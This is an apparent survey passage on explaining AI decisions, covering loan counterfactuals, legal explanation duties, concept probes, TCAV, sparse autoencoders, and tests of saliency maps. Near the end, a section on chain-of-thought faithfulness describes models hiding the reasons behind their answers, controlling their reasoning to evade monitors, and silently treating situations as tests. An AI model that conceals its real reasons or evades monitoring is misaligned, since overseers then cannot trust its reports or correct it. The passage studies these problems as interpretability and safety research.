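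The two searches can give quite different advice. Suppose that earning an extra €10,000 would also help the applicant keep up with bills, so that next year's record shows one missed payment instead of two. An income of €40,000 would then be enough, because 1.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. An applicant who followed the advice to earn €50,000 would be seeking twice the necessary raise. Knock-on effects can also lower the score. If the lender's formula included time in the current job, an applicant who moved to a better-paid job could lose as many points as the raise added.

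*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method from Karimi and colleagues needs a full causal model of these effects, that such a model is often unavailable, and that no method can guarantee recourse without one. A later approach needs only a diagram of which variables affect which, but offers a high probability of success instead of a guarantee.

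Advice can also go out of date. The smallest change that leads to approval puts the applicant exactly at the threshold, so even a slight change to the model can reverse the decision. If the lender retrains the model on newer data and the constant in the formula falls from −1 to −1.1, the applicant who reached exactly €50,000 scores −0.1 and is refused again. The lender could ask for more than the minimum change, or promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

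Counterfactual advice can fail in a third way, when an applicant changes the input without changing what it stands for. An applicant who reaches €50,000 through a one-off bonus gets a higher score but may be no more likely to repay. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes recourse as changing both the decision and the real outcome, so that the bank approves the loan and the borrower repays it. The formula for a counterfactual includes only the decision. If many applicants inflated their incomes in this way, income would predict repayment less well, and the lender would have good reason to retrain the model, which would make the old advice obsolete.

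### Showing that a decision was wrong

A person seeking recourse takes the refusal as correct. Someone who wants to contest it as a mistake usually needs different information. Huang and Grote point out that the two purposes call for nearly separate sets of features, because recourse depends on features a person can change, while a complaint about discrimination concerns features such as race, sex and age. One counterfactual therefore can't be expected to serve both purposes.

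Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejected a job candidate and would still have done so if only her race or only her sex had been different, but would have interviewed a white man with the same record. Finding this requires testing combinations of protected attributes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A few counterfactuals that leave race unchanged are no evidence that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues show this with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not, although the same network scored both groups.

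Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical about what explanations can contribute. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an almost identical applicant would have received a loan. If two people that similar deserve the same decision, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant. They prove that when a counterfactual conflicts with a sound intuition of this kind, it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's data. A LIME coefficient with an implausible sign is weaker evidence, showing at best that the model's probability is inaccurate somewhere nearby. Most models have errors somewhere, so neither finding is enough to overturn a particular refusal.

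They propose three kinds of stronger evidence. One is proof that the lender used false information. If the applicant in the example can show that both missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the correct score is 0.2 and the lender's own model supports approval. Another is relevant information that the model never received, such as a document's version history showing that a student accused of cheating wrote the essay.

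The last kind is disagreement among equally good models. A lender could retrain its model 100 times with different random settings and find that 70 versions refuse the applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the 100 models are wrong about this person. The refusal therefore depended partly on chance, although the lender's own model may not be one of the wrong ones. Testing for such disagreement requires access to the training process, which an applicant does not have.

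Huang and Grote seem more hopeful about counterfactuals mainly because they ask only for enough evidence to start a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to reverse the decision. Both papers propose letting people submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the results, so that the lender no longer chooses the counterfactual. The applicant could then enter zero missed payments and see the refusal turn into an approval. But the applicant would only think of trying this if they knew that the lender had two missed payments on file.

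### What the law requires

Several laws oblige organisations to explain automated decisions. They differ in who must explain, and in what.

| Law | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Now |
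| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender that uses automated processing to assess a borrower must, on request, explain the assessment and have a person review it | Since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that let the organisation using it interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026, with doubts about its present effect |
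| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A creditor must give specific, principal reasons for a refusal | Now |

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that CK's credit standing was very good. The Court ruled that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, however complex the system. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret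 must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactuals by suggesting that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. A single counterfactual would probably still fall short, because the Court also requires that people can understand which of their data the firm used. "An income of €50,000 would have been enough" doesn't mention missed payments. One counterfactual for each feature would fill that gap. An attribution that listed both features would too, although it would not show how large a change was needed. The applicant with the false record would benefit more from another part of Article 15, which gives people access to their data so that they can check it.

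The firm must describe what it "actually applied", which in effect requires its explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's account was easy to understand, but the Austrian court saw clear signs that it was untrue.

The GDPR duty covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, though the Court has read this broadly. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the earlier SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court treated a credit agency's score as itself a decision where the lender gives it a determining role. The Consumer Credit Directive goes further and applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. It requires an explanation of the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. A counterfactual can help explain the effect but not the risks, such as a high error rate for applicants with short credit histories. Information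 about such risks comes from testing the model on groups of people.

### The AI Act's moving dates

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

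The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so people have formally had this right since 2 August 2026. But the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Another provision exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that does not significantly change its model's design might therefore stay outside the Act for years. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for credit decisions.

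Where Article 86 does apply, it covers decisions in which a person had the final word. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the organisation using the system, which relies on the provider's Article 13 instructions for the information it needs. If the decision followed the score, a counterfactual or an attribution can contribute to the "main elements of the decision", but neither can describe the system's role in the procedure. No calculation on the model will reveal whether a loan officer read the file or approved every recommendation within seconds, which is why the duties to log a system's use matter here.

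### Principal reasons in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but its credit law includes a narrow and demanding one. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the notice of refusal must give specific reasons, identify the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors the creditor "actually considered or scored". The notice does not have to tell the applicant how to get approved next time.

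Two circulars from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) barred lenders from claiming that a model was too complex to explain, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addressed lenders who choose an ill-fitting reason from the regulation's sample form. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the statutory duty remains. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports a new circular to similar effect in May 2026. *Data Governance*, published in October 2026, mentions only the withdrawals, so the status of the guidance is uncertain.

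Attribution suits this duty better than a counterfactual because it ranks the factors, but the ranking again depends on the baseline. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000 and has missed one payment. Compared with that average, the refused applicant loses 0.4 points for income and 0.5 for missed payments, so missed payments are the principal reason. Applicants who only just pass might average €45,000 and 1.6 missed payments. Compared with them, the same applicant loses 0.6 points for income and 0.2 for missed payments, so income is the principal reason. The official commentary on Regulation B permits both comparisons, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same person different principal reasons.

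With a two-feature formula, the points are at least exact. But if a lender with a complex model takes its reasons from LIME, and LIME's approximation fits the model poorly, the notice may name factors that had little effect on the score, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

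## Concepts inside the model, and the model's own account

Feature attributions and counterfactuals describe a decision in terms of parts of the input, such as pixels. People often think in larger units. A radiologist, for example, looks for fluid in the lung, which no single pixel shows. Concept-based explanations try to link these larger units, called concepts, to something inside the model.

Concepts are usually linked to a model through its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output. Each layer produces a list of these numbers, so each input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space. Finding the direction shows that information about the concept is present, but not that the model uses it. The main methods differ in how far they establish whether it does.

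| Method | Labelled examples it needs | What it outputs | Present or used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Inputs with and without the concept | A prediction of whether the concept is there | Present |
| TCAV | Examples of the concept, random examples, and inputs from the class in question | The share of the class for which a small step towards the concept raises the class score | Used, if the direction really stands for the concept |
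| Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels for the training data | A score for each concept, from which the model computes its output | Used, but the score may carry more than the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, though someone must name the results | A short list of active components | Present, unless someone also edits the components and watches the output |

### Linear probes

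A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It usually has the form p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. Fitting the probe does not change the model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simpler version, which averages the activations over many contexts that involve cats. In a network with three neurons, the average might be [0.8, 0, 0.35], and the line from zero to that point is the direction for "cat".

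In the X-ray case, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the hospital. A probe would be more relevant because it would test whether the pneumonia classifier's own activations distinguish the hospitals. The developer needs only the hospital recorded for each image and a set of images held back for testing. The held-back images are needed because a probe with thousands of activations as inputs can fit a few hundred labels by chance.

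Madsen and colleagues note that a probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Suppose a layer of the classifier has two activations, h₁ for the cloudiness of the lungs and h₂ for the hospital, and the pneumonia score is 3h₁. A probe could predict the hospital from h₂ without error, but changing h₂ would not affect the score.

To test whether the classifier uses the probe's direction v, scaled to length 1, the developer can remove it by replacing the activations h with h − (h·v)v and then running the rest of the network. If the pneumonia scores change, the classifier depends on something along that direction. If they don't, the network may contain a second copy of the information in a direction that the probe didn't find. The edited activations may also be unlike those of any real image, a problem that greyed-out patches also cause for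 feature attribution.

### TCAV

Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in 2018. It measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user chooses. To find out whether stripes matter to an image classifier's score for "zebra", it works as follows:

1. Collect some images of striped things and some random images. A few dozen of each can be enough.
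2. Record their activations at one layer and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.
3. For each zebra image x, compute S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v. Here h(x) is the image's activations and g is the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.
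4. Report the share of zebra images for which this is so:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

A result of 0.9 means that the step would raise the score for 90% of the zebra images. The formula counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, regardless of its size, so the result does not show how much of the score is due to stripes. To guard against chance, Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times with different random images and reject a concept whose results do not differ reliably from 0.5.

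TCAV comes closer than a probe to showing that the network uses a concept, because it includes the part of the network that produces the output. But its result depends on how well the direction v represents the concept. If most of the striped images are shirts photographed in a studio, v may partly represent clothing or studio lighting, and refitting it with new random images won't remove the error. The user therefore needs to know where the concept images came from.

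The direction can be wrong even when the images are well chosen, because the classifier can give weight to a suppressor variable. Suppose that, like the blood pressure reading and the age in the earlier example, activation h₁ carries the concept plus noise, and activation h₂ carries only noise that is correlated with the noise in h₁. The best linear classifier for the concept has the weights (1, −0.8). If the rest of the network uses only h₂ and computes the class score as −h₂, the gradient is (0, −1). Then S(x) = (0 × 1) + (−1 × −0.8) = 0.8 for every image, and TCAV gives the maximum score of 1. But the class score is unrelated to the concept, because h₂ has the same distribution whether or not the concept is present.

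The averaging method avoids this mistake. The average of h₁ differs by 2 between the two groups and the average of h₂ is the same in both, so the direction is (2, 0) and the sensitivity is zero. Averages still pick up anything else that separates the two sets of images, such as the studio lighting.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. One part of the network, φ, turns the input x into a list of concept scores c, and a second part, ψ, computes the output y from those scores alone:

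x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c).

Training combines two losses. One penalises concept scores that differ from the concept labels, and the other penalises wrong final outputs. In the original design, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, ψ is linear, so the output is a weighted sum and each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly. A user can also correct a concept score and recalculate the output. However, somebody must label the training data for every concept, not just for the final answer.

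Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information other than the concept. Suppose an employer trains such a model on past hiring decisions, which favoured men, and one of its concepts is "plays sports". The model gives the following scores for that concept:

| Applicant | True label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Man who plays sports | 1 | 0.9 |
| Woman who plays sports | 1 | 0.7 |
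| Man who does not | 0 | 0.3 |
| Woman who does not | 0 | 0.1 |

Every score is correct when rounded to the nearest whole number, so an accuracy test would show no errors. But a man's score is always 0.2 higher than a woman's with the same record. If ψ gives sports a weight of 5, that difference becomes a full point. The explanation would list 4.5 points for sports for the man and 3.5 for the woman, without mentioning gender.

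The two losses help to produce this result. Lowering a woman's score from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the concept loss slightly, but it reduces the other loss by more if gender predicts the old decisions. Training φ on the concept labels first, and fixing it before training ψ, removes this trade-off. Some leakage can remain, though. If the training applications mention football more often than netball, φ may score football players with more confidence, and the scores then carry some information about gender.

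Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach ψ would stop the leakage in the table, though it would usually reduce accuracy. The concept can still favour one gender after rounding. If 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants play sports, a weight of 5 gives men an average advantage of 1.5 points even with perfect labels. That advantage comes from a real difference in the data, and an auditor can see the weight and question it. To detect leakage, the auditor must compare the scores of men and women who have the same true label, which requires records of both gender and sports.

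A fixed list of concepts also leaves things out. Madsen and colleagues describe generative versions that add an "unknown" channel for whatever the labelled concepts miss. An extra loss pushes the two sets of internal vectors toward right angles. They use a related layer in their language model, Steerling-8B. This design makes it possible to measure how much of an output passes through named concepts. The rest has no human-readable explanation, even if its arithmetic contribution is exact.

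### Sparse autoencoders

Probes, TCAV and bottlenecks can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find concepts without labels. It is needed because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Astral Codex Ten illustrates a possible explanation with three neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", then no neuron has a meaning of its own. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks do this on a large scale, storing more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction.

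An SAE is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It first turns the activations x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The entries of z are called latents, and each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The SAE is usually trained to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which penalises both errors in rebuilding the activations and high total activity in the latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In a typical setting, about 160 latents were active per token.

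A latent has no name when training ends, so a common procedure is to show a language model the passages that activate the latent most and ask for a description, such as "expressions of future deadlines". To test the description, a second language model uses only that description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

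Korznikov and colleagues checked whether good scores on tests like this one mean that SAEs recover the model's real concepts. They first used artificial data, creating 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combining about 20 of them in each example. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents. When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200, yet its reconstructions accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the data, so an SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK found 43% and the other three types found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

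### Random baselines

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with handicapped ones. One version had a frozen decoder, which means that its directions stayed at their random starting values. Another had a frozen encoder, in which random numbers decided what each latent responds to. A "soft-frozen" decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

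On one test, fully random directions did as well as learned ones. This test picks the single latent that best matches a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it predicts that concept. In one setting, the BatchTopK sparse autoencoder scored 0.70 both when trained normally and when its decoder was frozen at random values, and 0.65 when its encoder was frozen instead. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

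The other tests separated the versions more clearly. For JumpReLU, another type of SAE, the share of variance explained was 0.85 after normal training, 0.79 with the soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 with the decoder frozen, and 0.60 with the encoder frozen. An editing test replaced the latents for "Paris" with some of those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. A normal BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen version 0.78. On descriptions, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the normal one 0.90.

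Most of the near-ties therefore involve the soft-frozen version, which is a poor substitute for a random decoder. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a chosen direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder has plenty of room to learn. The encoder was also free to learn in both versions with a restricted decoder. The results show that a readable description is poor evidence that an SAE has found one of the model's own concepts, but they do not show that training an SAE achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present them as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict against SAEs, and suggest that a new type of SAE should have to beat these baselines clearly.

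In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether SAEs are needed at all. Cammarata helped develop the superposition hypothesis but now thinks the field misread its main evidence. A famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars turned out to respond to a V shape. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) had one main function, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Mowshowitz considers the work important but overstated in places, and notes that the 90% is not comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%.

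Neurons have a clear advantage over latents because the network certainly computes with them. But the lesson of the random baselines applies to neurons too. If a patient observer can find a unifying description for nearly anything, the 90% figure may partly reflect the observer's ingenuity. Researchers could measure how much by describing random combinations of neurons in the same way and testing both sets of descriptions on new text.

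### Why a stated reason need not be the operative one

A language model can also generate its own explanation. Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

However, the answer also depends directly on the question, through activations that never appear as text. Suppose a model assesses a loan application, and the applicant's postcode alone is enough to make it refuse. The model may still write about missed payments, because the loan decisions in its training text usually give reasons of that kind. The stated reason is relevant and may be true of the applicant, but it did not cause the refusal if the model would have refused without the missed payments.

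Hint experiments test for this gap by giving the model a known reason to choose a particular answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. Suppose that over 100 questions a model chooses the hinted answer 20 times without the hint and 70 times with it, so the hint changed about 50 answers. If only 10 of the written explanations mention the professor, at least 40 of those answers came with an explanation that left out a decisive reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

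The method covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant, and a model that mentions the hint may not have relied on it. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that reason only in activations, and tried to detect reliance on hints in both. Success depended less on whether the reasoning was written out than on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals and on whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that can support it. An arithmetic problem has few valid routes to its answer, but someone can write a plausible argument for almost any option in a general-knowledge quiz.

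Researchers who want to detect bad behaviour often test only for monitorability, a weaker property than faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or identify what the model does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that preserves information about the output in the written reasoning, without labels for particular behaviours or feedback from a monitor. This training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, for example through pressure to keep their reasoning short. But reasoning can predict an output well without having caused it. In the loan example, a paragraph about missed payments would predict refusal well even if it played no part in the decision.

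### Training models to describe their own behaviour

Another approach is to train the model on facts about its own behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, collected those facts by experiment, mainly with the language model Qwen3-8B. They ran it on an input with a cue, such as "Hint: A", and again without the cue. If the answer was A with the hint and B without it, the correct reply to "If the cue were removed, how would the answer change?" was that it would change to B. They then trained the model to give such replies, using the objective

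L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))].

The first term rewards the correct explanation e for each question q about behaviour. The second penalises the model for moving away from the answers y that the original model, p₀, gave to ordinary inputs x, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Training still changes the model's behaviour somewhat, so the explanations it learns from become outdated. After training, the model might answer B with or without the hint. If it has only memorised the old pattern, it will reply that removing the hint changes the answer to B, whereas if its explanations follow its current behaviour, it will reply that nothing changes.

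Guo and colleagues tested this on three tasks, looking at cases where the old and the current behaviour required different explanations. In these cases, the model's reply matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints and 82% for judging personal disputes, where the cue presented the story in the first or third person. The match was 63% for refusals, where the cue gave the user a role such as novelist. Refusals were harder partly because another language model had to judge whether each free-form response was a refusal. These percentages cover only the cases of disagreement, so they don't measure the explanations' overall accuracy.

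With λ = 0 the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. The effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations must stay fairly close to the model's current behaviour, but a test with different learning rates indicates that this is not the whole reason.

They also looked for a mechanism shared by the model's answers and its explanations of them. They copied activations from one prompt to another at many positions in the network and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ = 0. Some correlation is expected because the question about behaviour contains the original input, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than the 0.89 alone. This difference suggests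 that the training led the model to reuse the computation behind its answers when it describes them.

The main limitation for a practical user is having to name the cue in the question. A loan officer could ask whether removing the postcode would change the decision, and might get a reliable reply. But the officer must already suspect the postcode, and with access to the model could remove it and see whether the decision changes. The training would be much more useful if it also improved a model's replies to the open question of why it refused the loan. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models have full access to their own computations.

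### The position at the end of 2026

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. They studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing any steps, and how well the models can control what their reasoning looks like. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without written steps, and some changes of architecture improved this ability too. Later training by reinforcement learning, and training on text generated by other models, could increase control over the reasoning. A model that doesn't need to write a step down may leave it out, and a model that can control its reasoning could use that ability to evade a monitor, though neither ability proves that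 a particular chain of thought is unfaithful.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey cites this as a reason to inspect activations directly. It is also one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems.

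Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, inspect activations directly by translating them into text with two copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The method needs no concept labels, and its output is already in words, whereas an SAE's outputs are complex objects that still need interpreting, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing this down.

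Training doesn't explicitly reward a description for being true, and it doesn't penalize a false detail if the second copy has learned how to interpret it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings by independent methods. Like a probe, even an accurate description can't show whether the model uses the information described. For example, the method can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender from context, but researchers would have to change that part of the activation and run the model again to learn whether gender affected the answer.

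## Testing explanations against the model and with their users

Researchers use computational tests to check whether an explanation matches what the model computes, and experiments with people to check whether it helps them make better decisions. A good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the other, because people can ignore an accurate explanation or follow a false one.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the computational tests and found 362 publications that introduced a test or a new variant of one. It sorted the tests into 41 groups, 18 of which directly address faithfulness. Few of the tests have a threshold that separates a good explanation from a bad one, and researchers have not agreed on which tests to use when. There is usually no correct answer to compare an explanation with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark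 for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Each test therefore needs a measurable substitute for the correct answer.

### Deleting features

A deletion test removes the features with the highest scores and runs the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change sharply. Testers can also delete the features with the lowest scores first. The output should then stay much the same until many features are gone, and an early change means the explanation missed something. Dembinsky and colleagues list 75 publications with such tests.

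The test assumes that the output changes because the model has lost information it was using. It can miss a feature the model uses if another feature provides the same information. If a classifier can recognise a hospital from either the metal token or the scanner's border, deleting the token may change nothing, even though the classifier uses it. The test can also suggest that the model uses pixels it doesn't, because deleting pixels can create an unfamiliar input, as with the greyed-out patches described earlier, and the output may then change whichever pixels are missing.

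Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images. The original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images, so a sharp drop in accuracy after deletion is weak evidence that the deleted pixels were important.

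### Retraining without the deleted features

Their alternative is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored pixels in each, trains new networks on the modified images and measures their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute many attributions from noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance.

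Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images but changes what the test measures, because the attributions describe the original network, not the new ones. For example, Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the 12 uninformative features as most important. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly reduced accuracy, which they count as a failure of the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began deleting the informative features.

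However, all 16 features contained the same noise term. The 12 uninformative features were therefore suppressor variables, like age in the blood pressure example, and a least-squares model gives them weight. The deletion test correctly showed that the original model relied on them, and ROAR correctly showed that a new model could work without them. Developers need the deletion test to find out what the present model uses, and ROAR to decide which features to collect next year.

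A map's shape can also raise its ROAR score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each image in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used the model. Accuracy after retraining was 70.99% with scattered random pixels deleted, and 28.15% with a single random rectangle of the same area deleted. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, whereas scattered gaps leave its outline visible. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a far better explanation, though both patterns are equally uninformative about the model.

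This suggests an easy way to improve a score, which is to blur the map so that its high values form solid patches. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Let A be the original map, Ã the blurred one, X the image, and Z the model and the method that produced the map. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Yet Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions, it did so in 78 of 81.

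They also give a small example in which the maps score perfectly but contain no information about the model. The label always equals the first of two features, and the original map points to one feature or the other depending on the model. Processing then makes every map point to the first feature. The score is perfect because deleting that feature always removes the information that determines the label.

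### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic requirement, that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when the model loses that learning. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. The network reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

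Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training data. Even an untrained network can therefore produce a map that traces the outline of a bird and looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

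Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as randomisation began, but the outline of the bird remained visible. The formula multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so part of the picture appears in the map whatever the weights are. Someone who only looked at the maps could have mistaken those from the memorising network for genuine explanations.

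Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, so a method that used the weights to generate meaningless numbers would also pass. Failing is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. If an image shows one object on an empty background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

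The same method can therefore do well on one test and badly on another:

| Method | Random weights or labels | Retraining without the top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | No better than random pixels |
| SmoothGrad (average of gradients from noisy copies) | Map changes substantially with random labels | Worse than a single gradient |
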